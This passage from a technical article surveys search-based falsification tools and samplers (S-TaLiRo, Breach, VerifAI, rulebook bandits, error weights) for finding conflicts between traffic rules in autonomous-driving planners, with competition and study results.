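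In simple scenes, engineers can write the edge into the objective by hand. ATheNA, another tool in the 2026 competition, minimises a weighted average of robustness and a score that the engineer supplies. According to Khandait and colleagues, its developers wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each benchmark, and for two gear-changing rules they gave robustness a weight of zero. For the stopped car, such a score could reward gaps that fall between the sidestep distance and the stopping distance, both of which have short formulas. A scene with a bend, a wet road and three other cars has no such formulas, so the search has to find the edges from simulations.

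## Choosing a tool and an optimiser

Once the engineer has chosen an objective, a tool such as S-TaLiRo, Breach or VerifAI can run the search. All three use the same basic loop of picking a scenario, running the simulator and scoring the run. They differ mainly in how the user describes the search space and which simulators they connect to. Each offers several optimisers. Some optimisers can need far more simulations than others, although on some problems hardly any of them beats random sampling.

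### S-TaLiRo and Ψ-TaLiRo

S-TaLiRo runs in Matlab. The user builds the system as a Simulink model with input ports, then gives the toolbox the model's name, the permitted initial conditions, a range and a number of control points for each input, and the formula. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, lists simulated annealing, ant colony optimisation, the cross-entropy method and genetic algorithms among S-TaLiRo's optimisers. Ernst et al. (2020), in *ARCH-COMP 2020*, report that in that year's falsification competition S-TaLiRo mostly used another optimiser, a stochastic method with adaptive restarts.

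Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version. According to *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021), its main function takes a formula, a system, an optimiser and a set of options. The options include ranges for fixed parameters, such as a starting speed, and control points for inputs that vary over time. For example, using five control points to vary the speed of a car ahead during a ten-second run adds five numbers to the search space. The function returns every sample with its robustness. A small example in PSY-TaLiRo's *Welcome to Ψ-TaLiRo* runs one attempt of 100 samples on a single input between 18 and 22.

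The system can be a set of differential equations or a "black box", meaning any function that turns the sampled values into a time-stamped trajectory. The function can call Simulink, the robot simulator Webots, the drone autopilot PX4 or real hardware. Users can also write their own optimiser as a Python function. PSY-TaLiRo explains that they can evaluate several samples in parallel.

A conflict search can use this freedom by putting the inner search over ego trajectories inside the black box. For each scenario, the black box would compute the conflict margin m and return it as a constant signal. Trying to falsify the formula "always (m > 0)" then minimises the conflict margin. The user can also choose between stopping at the first violation and using the whole budget. Using the whole budget is better for mapping a band of conflicts.

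### Breach

Breach is another Matlab toolbox built around Simulink models and STL requirements. It can falsify a requirement with various optimisers, including CMA-ES, and Verimag also recommends it for checking formulas on existing data, for random testing and for parameter sweeps, which run the simulator at regular steps through a range. A sweep may be enough for a conflict search with only two scenario parameters. Thirty speeds and thirty gaps make 900 scenarios, which is enough to map the stopped-car conflict.

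Input signals can be defined by control points or by a fixed shape with a few parameters. For instance, a sine wave with two parameters, period and amplitude, could describe another car weaving in its lane. Donzé (2020) writes that the car industry uses Breach and describes an extension, BreachFlows, with features for industrial users. Breach suits a team whose planner is already a Simulink model. A team that simulates traffic in a separate program such as CARLA would probably have to build its own connection to Breach.

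### VerifAI with Scenic

VerifAI is a Python toolkit. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists its three inputs as the system, a model of the system's environment and a metric that may have several objectives. The user describes the environment with explicit parameter ranges or a Scenic program like the one for the stopped car. The rules can be temporal-logic formulas. They can also be a cost function (*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, 2021), and a conflict search could use the conflict margin as that function.

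*VERIFAI* (2019) divides the toolkit's samplers into passive ones, which ignore the results of earlier runs, and active ones, which use them. The passive samplers include uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread samples evenly over the search space. The paper also lists simulated annealing as passive, although its usual form depends on the score of each run. The active samplers are Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method, which shifts its sampling distribution towards the scenarios that scored worst. A bandit sampler, added later, handles prioritised rules.

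VerifAI returns counterexamples and collects them in an error table, which the user can analyse for features associated with failures. For conflicts, a simple correlation can miss a relevant feature. In the stopped-car example at 25 m/s, the conflicts occur at gaps between 42 and 53 metres, near the middle of a range from 20 to 80 metres, so the correlation between gap and conflict is close to zero.

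For driving, VerifAI's main advantage is that Scenic can already describe roads, lanes and the behaviour of other road users. *Scenic* (2020) reports industrial case studies on a Boeing aircraft navigation system in the simulator X-Plane and on the Apollo driving software in the simulator LGSVL. Scenic programs also run in CARLA, the simulator used in the STADA study.

### A motorway search with safe-distance rules

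*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) describes a complete driving search run with S-TaLiRo. The search used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules about how a car must respond when it gets too close to another. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too short. If the lengthwise distance was the last to become unsafe, the ego vehicle may not accelerate harder than 4.5 m/s² for the first half-second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the sideways distance was the last, similar limits apply to the ego vehicle's sideways movement.

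The scene was a straight three-lane motorway with the ego vehicle and two other cars. S-TaLiRo chose their starting positions and speeds, the ego vehicle's initial heading, and the movements of the other two. It passed these values to Sim-ATAV, an add-on for testing automated vehicles, which ran a ten-second simulation in Webots and returned the trajectories. The test software converted them into lane coordinates and then into the signals used in the formula, such as safe distances and sideways speeds. A monitor computed the robustness, and simulated annealing used it to choose the next scenario.

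For comparison, Hekmatnejad and colleagues also checked a simple collision rule, which requires a fixed minimum distance from other cars:

| Search | Runs | Broke the collision rule | Broke the RSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 229 (23%) |
| Minimise robustness of the collision rule | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 594 (59%) |
| Minimise robustness of the RSS rules | 350 | 300 (86%) | 58 (17%) |

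The optimiser worked well on the collision rule, but when used to search directly for RSS violations, it found them in a smaller share of runs than random sampling did. Hekmatnejad and colleagues still consider it the faster way to find a violation. That advantage is hard to see here, because 23% of random runs violate RSS, so random sampling needs only four or five runs on average to find a violation.

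The optimiser's violations were also less varied. In 35 of its 58 violations, the worst breach was the ego vehicle accelerating too hard, compared with 33 of 229 in random sampling. The scale problem may be the cause, because the RSS formula takes one minimum over distances, speeds and accelerations, but a single search of 350 runs is too little evidence to tell.

In the random sample, 384 runs broke the collision rule and kept the RSS rules, and 19 did the opposite. All 403 are planner trade-offs. Hekmatnejad and colleagues discard the 384 as meaningless for testing the controller, since the ego vehicle had responded properly. Anyone searching for conflicts would have to examine them further. If another car swerved into the ego vehicle and the contact was unavoidable, the collision rule was impossible to keep, so the run is not a forced conflict. If hard acceleration would have avoided the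 contact but broken the RSS limit, the run may be a forced conflict.

These counts depend heavily on the RSS settings. The standard formula for the safe distance also uses how hard the car ahead can brake, which is set to only 2.5 m/s² here. At 25 m/s, that car would need 125 metres to stop, while the ego vehicle would need 106 metres including its reaction time. The formula therefore gives a safe distance of zero, so the ego vehicle could drive bumper to bumper at that speed and the distance would still count as safe.

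### Which optimiser suits which search

The choice depends mostly on how long a simulation takes, how many parameters the search has and how rare the conflicts are.

Simulated annealing needs only one score per run and almost no computation of its own, so it suits fast simulators and searches with many runs. But it makes little use of earlier runs, because each new candidate depends only on the current one.

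CMA-ES also learns which parameters should change together. This helps in the stopped-car example, where the gap at which the rules conflict grows with speed, so the conflicts form a diagonal strip in the space of speeds and gaps. The method needs numerical parameters and works poorly with choices such as which lane a car starts in. ForeSee, the tool that uses QB-robustness, offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed the other optimisers.

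Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of every untested scenario and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tries a scenario whose robustness is likely to be low or is still very uncertain. This takes more computation per step, so it is worth using when simulations are slow and there are few parameters. It suits the conflict margin because each evaluation involves three searches over ego trajectories.

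ConBO-LS, a version available in Ψ-TaLiRo, handles several requirements at once. If short gaps lower the robustness of both the clearance rule and a comfort rule, a run that measures one also gives information about the other. ConBO-LS uses this dependence to concentrate on the requirements that look easiest to break, and after breaking one it continues with the rest. With a single requirement, it reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. ConBO-LS only looks for violations, and breaking any one rule is enough, but the same kind of model could show where one traffic rule's robustness rises as another's falls, which is where a conflict is likely.

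Surrogate methods replace the simulator for most of the search. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate, fits a fast approximation to a few runs and searches that instead. It then checks each violation on the real model and refits the approximation if the violation does not occur there. FlexiFal uses a decision tree, which divides the search space by thresholds on the parameters. These thresholds could give engineers a readable description of a conflict, such as "speed above 24 m/s and gap between 42 and 53 metres".

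Tree search is suitable when the optimiser must first select which part of the problem to focus on. ForeSee searches over the parts of the formula, while the rapidly-exploring random tree from the previous section searches over traffic states.

Reinforcement learning chooses inputs during the run. CRLFal, for example, observes the system's output so far, picks the next stretch of input and receives a reward based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. This suits scenarios in which other road users should adapt to the ego vehicle. In a conflict search, however, the engineer has to decide what those road users do when the ego vehicle tries a different manoeuvre. If they repeat their recorded movements, they may drive into it in ways that no attentive driver would. If they keep following a policy trained to cause violations, they may block every way out, so the conflict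 depends on a hostile driver.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The falsification competition ARCH-COMP compares these methods on shared models. Khandait and colleagues report that each tool in the 2026 competition had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial, with uniform random sampling as the baseline. The organisers independently checked submitted inputs where their software supported the model. Some of the violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that learns a finite-state model of the system, failed this check because the tool does not account for signal values between samples.

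Teams could either choose the form of their input signals or use a fixed format. Ernst et al. (2021) note in *ARCH-COMP 2021* that the fixed format makes results more comparable but compares tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach only on their optimisers. This restriction is an advantage for someone choosing an optimiser.

Three of the requirements join several rules with "and":

- AT6abc concerns a car with an automatic gearbox. If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds, below 50 for the first 8 and below 65 for the first 20.
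- CCx is the rule from the previous section about the gaps between five cars in a row.
- NNx requires a magnet under the control of a neural network to rise above 3.2 within a second and then settle near 2.

AT6abc is the closest to a search for planner trade-offs, because a violation has to keep the engine limit while breaking a speed limit. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets:

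| Tool | Method | AT6abc, free format | AT6abc, fixed format | CCx, free format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random sampling | 10 (59) | 10 (149) | 7 (338) |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 10 (66) | 10 (239) | 10 (232) |
| ForeSee | Tree search and CMA-ES | 10 (163) | 10 (163) | 10 (102) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written scores | 10 (183) | 10 (205) | 10 (269) |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 | 6 (568) | 6 (446) |
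| FalCAuN | Automata learning | 10 (616) | – | 0 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | – | 10 (43) | 10 (40), fixed format |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree | – | 10 (200) | 10 (1,100), fixed format |
| GLLMPro | Language model | – | 10 (351) | – |

On AT6abc, random sampling needed fewer simulations than every guided method in the free format, and only CRLFal needed fewer in the fixed format. On CCx, which is harder, several guided methods succeeded in every trial, while random sampling failed in three. In the fixed format, random sampling succeeded on CCx in six trials and ATheNA in three. ATheNA's successes took an average of just 47 simulations, so a method can have a low average and still fail often.

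The format mattered most for NNx. None of the tools tested on it in the free format found a violation. In the fixed format, even random sampling succeeded in eight of ten trials, with an average of 457 simulations. ARIsTEO and ATheNA succeeded in all ten, with averages of 142 and 228.

The ConBO-LS figures come from the 2025 competition, and the method had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. This makes its results look worse than those of tools with a full budget for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, which seems right given these differences.

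Guided search helps most when violations are rare. On AT1, the rule that the car must stay below 120 for 20 seconds, random sampling found no violations in ten trials totalling 15,000 runs. Probably fewer than 1 in 5,000 permitted inputs violate the rule. CRLFal found a violation in every trial, after 31 simulations on average.

The stopped-car conflict is common by comparison. The Scenic program varies the speed from 15 to 30 m/s and the gap from 20 to 80 metres, and about 13% of these combinations are forced conflicts. Random sampling would find one after seven or eight scenarios on average, so an optimiser would help little. But if the conflict also required an oncoming car and a following lorry, each in a position that occurs once in 20 samples, it would appear about once in 3,000 scenarios. A sensible approach is therefore to start with a few hundred random scenarios and use an optimiser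 only if they contain no conflicts.

### Language models as optimisers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier on top of Ψ-TaLiRo. The language model receives the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent samples. Each sample includes its robustness, the moment that determined the robustness, and some output values. The model then proposes one new input. The tool used gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort, with a limit of 100 simulations. Compared with the 2025 competition results, LLM-Falsifier placed first on 14 of the 21 specifications, including two ties.

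It also succeeded in all ten trials on each of the three joint requirements. It needed an average of 3.1 simulations for AT6abc, 9.0 for CCx and 1.0 for NNx. The best 2025 tool, FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had needed 6.4, 110.5 and 192.3.

Much of the gain on the car model comes from the names. When gpt-5-nano saw the inputs only as numbered dimensions, it needed 25 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one trial. When it also had the formula and words such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed 1.4, since anyone who understands the words will try full throttle. Names cannot explain the result on NNx, because gpt-5-nano also broke that requirement at the first attempt without them. It may have proposed a simple input, such as a constant value, which random sampling almost never produces.

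The method never found a violation of two of the gear-changing rules, whose robustness stays at fixed levels and so gives the model little information. On a requirement for the magnet controller, it succeeded in one of ten trials, while random sampling succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average.

It is also slow. On the car model, each step took 82 seconds, so the three steps for AT6abc took about four minutes. Random sampling would be faster whenever a simulation takes less than about four seconds. The slowness matters less for the conflict margin, because a single evaluation can take hundreds of simulations.

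GLLMPro shows how much the set-up matters. It used the larger gpt-5, but with low reasoning effort, batches of up to eight proposals and no output trajectories in its prompt. It needed 351 simulations for AT6abc, more than twice as many as random sampling in the same format.

A language model could probably guess from the traffic rules that a stopped car and a blocked neighbouring lane will cause a conflict. The numbers are harder to guess, because the stopped-car conflict doesn't occur at an extreme value like full throttle. It occurs at intermediate gaps, which are long enough to swerve but too short to stop. A language model could propose the layout and a numerical optimiser could then search the ranges. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest a similar combination for falsification in general.

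### One combined reward or several

A reinforcement learner testing two rules can either add their rewards together or keep them separate. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, using Interfuser, a neural-network driving system, in CARLA. At each step, the learner gave one of two other cars an instruction such as "change lane left" or "brake hard". The five requirements covered distance, time to collision, finishing the route, smooth driving and keeping a speed similar to that of surrounding traffic.

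Wu and colleagues trained the single-objective learner on the average of two rewards. They trained the multi-objective learner on both rewards with different weights, so that it learned to optimise for either goal or a mixture. They tested all ten pairs of requirements on six roads, with 1,200 training episodes and 100 test episodes. Both learners clearly outperformed random search in a pilot study.

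The multi-objective learner produced more scenarios in which the car broke both requirements, averaging 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 for the single-objective learner. Its scenarios were also more varied, but the single-objective learner's violations were slightly more severe. Both learners caused collisions about equally often. The differences were mostly small, and the advantage in joint violations was statistically significant for only three pairs of requirements, none of which included distance or time to collision.

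The combined reward needs care, partly because a collision earned 10 points on the distance and time-to-collision requirements, whereas all other rewards lay between 0 and 1. Adding the rewards brings back the scale problem, because one crash outweighs any amount of uncomfortable driving.

In a conflict search, variety matters more than severity, since an engineer wants to find different kinds of conflict. But Wu and colleagues count a scenario as critical only if the car breaks all the requirements at once. This criterion misses forced conflicts in which the planner keeps one rule, as does minimising the larger of two robustness values.

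### Testing a tool on a known conflict

In each of these benchmarks, the tool searches for an input that makes one fixed system violate its formula. In the gearbox model, the optimiser controls the pedals, so a violation shows only that someone could drive the car badly. A tool can therefore score perfectly in the competition without checking whether a better manoeuvre existed, which it would have to do to show that a conflict was forced.

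Engineers can test this part on a case with a known answer. For the stopped car approached at 25 m/s, a correct search reports conflicts only at gaps between 42 and 53 metres. A conflict reported at 60 metres means the inner search missed the option of braking, and one reported at 35 metres means the search didn't check that the clearance rule could be satisfied on its own. The same scene with braking at 10 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 5 m/s² makes a good second test, because the two rules then never conflict and any reported conflict is an error.

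## Searching with prioritised rulebooks

A search over several rules can also be guided by a rulebook, which compares two runs rule by rule and uses the priorities when different rules order the runs differently. The scores are not merged into one number, so distances are never compared with speeds and the scale problem disappears. VerifAI's bandit sampler for prioritised rules works this way. A later sampler uses a single number again, but builds it from the priorities.

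### When one run is worse than another

Censi and colleagues defined an order for picking the better of two trajectories, and a search for violations uses it in reverse. Run x is at least as bad as run y if

for every rule that y breaks more severely than x, x breaks some higher-ranked rule more severely than y.

If this also holds with x and y swapped, the two runs have the same score on every rule. If it holds in only one direction, one run is strictly worse. If it holds in neither, the rulebook does not rank them.

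As an example, take the stopped car at 25 m/s and a gap of 48 metres, and add a rule against collisions that outranks both the clearance rule and the lane rule. Those two stay unranked against each other. Violations have positive scores here, and zero means that the run kept the rule:

| Run | Collision: impact speed (m/s) | Clearance: shortfall (m) | Lane: distance over the boundary (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
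| Hold speed and lane | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Brake in the lane | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve 1.825 m | 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Swerve 2.8 m | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |

Holding speed is the worst run, followed by braking. Both swerves break the lane rule more severely than braking does, but braking leads to a collision, and the collision rule ranks higher. The rulebook does not rank the two swerves against each other, because neither causes a collision, and the short one is worse on clearance while the long one is worse on lane keeping.

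*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) distinguishes unranked rules from rules of equal rank. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge two rules of equal rank into one, for example by taking a weighted sum of their scores. With equal weights, both swerves score 1.95 and tie, while any other weights would make one of them worse. For unranked rules, nobody has agreed on any weights.

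Each rule's score must be zero for every run that obeys the rule. If the scores were plain robustness values and clearance outranked lane keeping, a car that passed an obstacle with 3 metres to spare would rank below one that passed with 5 metres to spare but drove in the wrong lane.

Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook's ordering of runs is transitive, meaning that if run x is at least as bad as run y, and y is at least as bad as run z, then x is at least as bad as z. A sampler can therefore keep a list of the worst runs so far and drop a run as soon as it finds a worse one.

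### The multi-armed bandit sampler

Viswanadha and colleagues built such a sampler in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. Zhang and colleagues' bandit, described earlier, chose which half of a formula to work on. This one chooses which part of each parameter's range to sample:

1. The sampler splits the range of every scenario parameter into equal buckets. With five buckets, a gap of 20 to 80 metres becomes five stretches of 12 metres.
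2. It samples every bucket once and from then on counts the visits to each.
3. Before each new run, it gives every bucket the value reward + √(2 ln t / visits), where t is the number of runs so far.
4. For each parameter, it takes the bucket with the highest value and draws a number at random from inside it. Ties are broken at random.
5. After the simulation, it notes which rules the run broke and compares this set with the maximal counterexamples, the sets of broken rules for which the search has found nothing worse.
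6. If no stored set is worse, it stores the new one, deletes any that the new one beats, and credits the buckets that the run came from.

The reward is based on these credits. The printed algorithm uses their raw number, but the text introducing it describes a proportion of visits. A raw count would soon outgrow the second term, so the proportion makes more sense.

Suppose that after 20 runs, the bucket for gaps of 44 to 56 metres has had six visits and three credits. Its value is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The bucket for 68 to 80 metres has had two visits and no credits, but its value is 1.73, so the sampler tries it next. If that run earns no credit either, the value falls to about 1.4 and the sampler returns to the first bucket.

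When the rulebook does not rank two sets of broken rules, the sampler stores both. This is useful when searching for conflicts, because the sampler can keep one region where the planner breaks the clearance rule and another where it breaks the lane rule.

The sampler chooses a bucket for each parameter separately, although a conflict usually depends on a combination of them. At 34 metres, for example, the stopped-car rules conflict if the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, but not if it is travelling at 30 m/s, because the clearance rule is then already impossible to keep. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest that future work analyse which parameters vary together.

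They also extended VerifAI to run several simulations at once. With five simulators in parallel, the tool completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in 30 minutes on seven driving scenarios. On these scenarios, which had a single distance rule, the bandit sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than the cross-entropy sampler but spread them more widely.

### A test with five rules

To test the sampler on several rules, Viswanadha and colleagues placed the ego vehicle and five other vehicles at random positions around a four-way intersection. All of them drove towards it and then went straight or turned. Each of the five rules required the ego vehicle to stay at least 5 metres from one of the others, measured between their centres. The table shows the largest number of rules broken:

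| Priorities | Sampler | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking of all five | Bandit | 4 | 5 |
| Partial ranking | Bandit | 4 | 5 |
| None | Bandit | 3 | 4 |

They also tried a single combined objective that counted a run as a violation only if it broke all five rules. With this objective, the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexamples.

That comparison changes both the objective and the sampler, so it cannot show which of them caused the failure. The all-or-nothing objective is a likely cause, because a sampler that learns from counterexamples gets little guidance until it finds the first one. The bandit sampler can use a run that breaks two rules to find one that breaks three.

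A single-number objective can reward partial progress. Wu and colleagues averaged the rewards for two requirements, so progress on either one counted, and their single-objective learner performed almost as well as the multi-objective one. The five-rule test is therefore evidence against one way of combining rules, rather than against combined objectives in general.

The numbers may be lower without priorities because one set of broken rules is then worse than another only if it contains all the same rules and at least one more. The list of maximal counterexamples can therefore grow long, spreading the credits over many buckets. But there is only one result for each setting, so a difference of one rule could be chance.

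### Error weights

The bandit sampler learns only from its current maximal counterexamples. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the drawback with five strictly ranked rules. The search first finds a run that breaks the four lower rules, then one that breaks only the top rule. The second run is worse under the ranking, so the sampler deletes the first, along with the record of which buckets led to it. Combining the two sets of buckets might have produced a run that breaks all five rules.

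Their own sampler keeps everything by giving each run an error value, which is the sum of the error weights of the rules it breaks. A rule with m rules ranked below it has the error weight 2^m, so breaking it always adds more than breaking all the rules below it. In the five-rule example, the run that breaks the four lower rules scores 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 and the run that breaks only the top rule scores 16, so both sets of buckets get almost the same credit.

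Another of their examples has four rules. Rule r4 is at the top, r3 and r2 share the rank below it, and r1 is at the bottom:

| Rule | Lower-ranked rules | Error weight |
|---|---|---|
| r4 | 3 | 8 |
| r3 | 1 | 2 |
| r2 | 1 | 2 |
| r1 | 0 | 1 |

A run that breaks r4, r2 and r1 has an error value of 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. The maximum is 13, so the normalised error value is 11/13, or about 0.85.

The sampler stores its results in two matrices, each with a row for every parameter and a column for every bucket. The error matrix E starts at zero, and the count matrix C starts at one. After each run, the sampler adds the error value to E and the maximum error value to C, in the cells for the buckets that the run came from. It then chooses the bucket with the highest value of

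E / C + √(δ ln t / C),

where δ controls how widely the search spreads its samples. In the four-rule example, the run above raises its buckets to 11/14, or 0.79, before the second term is added. If the next run from the same buckets breaks nothing, the ratio falls to 11/27, or 0.41.

With a long rulebook, a single visit almost removes this formula's second term. Ten strictly ranked rules have a maximum error value of 1,023, so each visit adds 1,023 to C. After 100 runs with δ = 2, the second term for a bucket with one visit is 0.81 in the four-rule example but only 0.09 with ten ranked rules. An engineer with a long rulebook would need a much larger δ to keep the search from settling too early.

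### Where error values and the rulebook disagree

An error value ranks all runs in a single order, including runs that the rulebook does not rank against each other. The *Multi-Objective Falsification* page of the VerifAI toolkit's documentation has an example with five distance rules, numbered 0 to 4. Rule 0 outranks rule 2, rule 1 outranks rule 3, and rules 2 and 3 both outrank rule 4. Rules 0 to 4 have error weights of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, respectively. The rulebook does not rank rule 0 against rule 3, but breaking rule 0 scores 4 and breaking rule 3 scores only 2.

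The difference depends only on how many rules are beneath each one. In the stopped-car rulebook, the clearance and lane rules both have a weight of 1. If an engineer adds two comfort rules below the lane rule but leaves them unranked against clearance, the lane rule's weight rises to 4. The search will then favour scenarios in which the planner leaves its lane, although nobody has decided that lane keeping matters more than clearance.

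The benchmark software described in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* includes both orders. One function compares two runs and can classify them as not comparable, and another gives each run an error value. It makes sense for a conflict search to guide the sampler with the error values and report results using the comparison function.

Error values also don't measure how badly a run breaks each rule. Chang, Xu and colleagues state that a run that is worse under the rulebook has a higher error value, but this can be false when severity counts. Suppose the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s in its lane in one run, and at 7 m/s while partly over the lane boundary in another. The first run is worse because its collision is more severe, but it has the lower error value because it breaks only two rules and the second run breaks all three. The statement holds when each rule counts only as kept or broken and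 the two runs break different sets of rules.

### Priorities that change during a run

A fixed rulebook can be awkward when the right priority changes during a scenario. In one of Chang, Xu and colleagues' scenarios, an obstruction blocks the ego vehicle's lane. One rule requires a safe distance from the obstruction, and the other forbids crossing the centreline. The centreline rule ranks higher until the vehicle is within a set distance of the obstruction, so that it does not cross too early. The obstruction rule then ranks higher, and is removed from the rulebook once the vehicle has passed.

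A dynamic rulebook changes during a scenario, and the software treats it as a sequence of fixed rulebooks. It cuts each trajectory at each rulebook change, scores each segment by its own rules, and sends the result to a separate sampler for that segment. The samplers take turns choosing scenarios.

They ran 300 simulations with each of three random seeds, giving 900 samples per segment. For comparison, they also used one fixed rulebook that ranked the two rules equally throughout. Halton sampling served as a baseline. The numbers are percentages of runs:

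| Segment and result | Error weights | Bandit | Halton | Error weights, fixed rulebook | Bandit, fixed rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away: broke a rule | 31.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Close: broke both rules | 58.8 | 50.1 | 27.3 | 50.9 | 43.4 |
| Past the obstruction: broke the centreline rule | 57.1 | 75.3 | 29.9 | 35.7 | 34.1 |

The dynamic rulebook was most helpful far from the obstruction, where its separate sampler could concentrate on early crossings. The error-weight sampler outperformed the older bandit in the first two segments, but the bandit did clearly better in the last one.

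That last segment has only one rule left, so every counterexample in it is maximal. The bandit therefore has nothing to discard, and the error weights add no information. If both samplers measure reward as a proportion, their formulas are almost the same, and the 18-percentage-point gap must come from chance or from details of the software. Three seeds are too few to tell which, because the runs within each seed depend on one another.

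The new sampler had the higher average error value in eight of the ten segments compared. One of the two exceptions involved a household robot fetching a box without getting too close to a person. In 600 samples, the bandit found violations in 92.5% of runs and the new sampler in 86.3%.

Some rulebooks cannot be written in advance. At an intersection where vehicles pass in order of arrival, every new vehicle adds distance and ordering rules. For such cases, Chang, Xu and colleagues use one sampler for the whole run and give it the average normalised error value over all segments. When the segments are known beforehand, a single sampler works less well than separate ones. In a lane-change scenario with two segments, it found violations in 64% and 37% of runs, compared with 74% and 51% for separate samplers.

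### Trade-offs in the lane-obstruction results

Close to the obstruction, every run broke at least one rule, whichever sampler was used. The average error values show which rule was broken in the runs that did not break both. The obstruction rule has a weight of 2 there and the centreline rule a weight of 1, so breaking only the centreline rule gives a normalised error value of one third, and breaking both gives 1. With the error-weight sampler, 58.8% of runs scored 1 and the overall average was 0.725. The remaining 41.2% must therefore have averaged one third, which means that they kept their distance from the obstruction but crossed the centreline.

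These runs are planner trade-offs. The same calculation gives 73% for Halton sampling, so the sampler that was best at finding runs that break the rulebook produced the fewest trade-offs. That sampler's design should lead to this result, because a run that breaks both rules always has a higher error value than one that breaks only the centreline rule.

The 100% violation rate does not show that the two rules conflict. Chang, Xu and colleagues describe them as impossible to satisfy together in this scene, but neither rule requires the car to get past the obstruction, so a car that can stop at a safe distance in its own lane satisfies both. The searched parameters include the distance at which the ego vehicle begins its lane change, which suggests that the controller was set up to go around the obstruction. If so, the violations result from the controller rather than the scene. Adding a rule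 that requires progress would produce a real conflict among the three rules.

### The ScenicRules falsification results

In the largest test so far, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues ran the ScenicRules benchmark's 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios with two planners. The rule-based planner follows a given route with a simple feedback controller. The learned planner is a reinforcement-learning policy that comes with the simulator, MetaDrive. A bandit sampler chose 30 sets of parameters for each scenario, and each run took about 20 seconds.

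A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks at least one rule. The last column gives the number of distinct combinations of broken rules:

| Scenarios | Planner | Counterexamples | Average normalised error value | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
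| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

The high counterexample ratios are less serious than they look, because a run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any one of more than a dozen rules. The average error values in the common scenarios are low. In a strict ranking, breaking only the top rule would give an error of about 0.5, so most of these violations probably involve lower-ranked rules.

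The ratios also suggest that many violations were avoidable. In the common scenarios without pedestrians, the rule-based planner kept every rule in 23% of its runs, and the learned planner did so in 3%. The sampler may have chosen somewhat harder parameters for the learned planner, but both drove the same 100 programs, so some of the difference probably comes from poor driving rather than from rules that no planner could have kept.

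Thirty runs per scenario is a small number for finding conflicts. The example settings in the ScenicRules documentation divide each parameter into five buckets, so thirty runs sample each bucket six times on average, and each combination of a speed bucket and a gap bucket about once. Such a search could easily miss a conflict that depends on three or four parameters.

### From violations to conflicts

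Priorities determine which rule should give way, but the definition of a forced conflict does not depend on them. If no trajectory satisfies both rules A and B, they still conflict when their ranks are reversed. A rulebook search can therefore identify scenarios worth examining, but its error values do not measure how likely a conflict is.

Two rules broken in the same run are only weak evidence that the rules conflict, because many rules overlap and so fail together. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues nevertheless take the hundreds of distinct combinations of broken rules as a sign of trade-offs between rules. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left across its path. The ego vehicle fails to yield and hits the car, which breaks the rules on collisions, front clearance and time to collision. All three violations come from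 the same mistake, and braking earlier might have prevented them.

In another, more promising run of the same program, the ego vehicle swerves and avoids the collision, but leaves the drivable area, its lane and the correct side of the road. The planner makes a trade-off by breaking lower-ranked rules while keeping a higher one, but this does not show that it had to break any.

Rulebook samplers tend to move away from such leads. Take the over-cautious planner in the stopped-car example at 25 m/s, with clearance ranked above lane keeping. The normalised error value is 1 at gaps below 42 metres, where it breaks both rules, one third between 42 and 65 metres, and zero above that. The second column of this table gives the average for each bucket:

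| Gap (m) | Clearance above lane keeping | Single rule: "if A then B" |
|---|---|---|
| 20–32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 32–44 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 44–56 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
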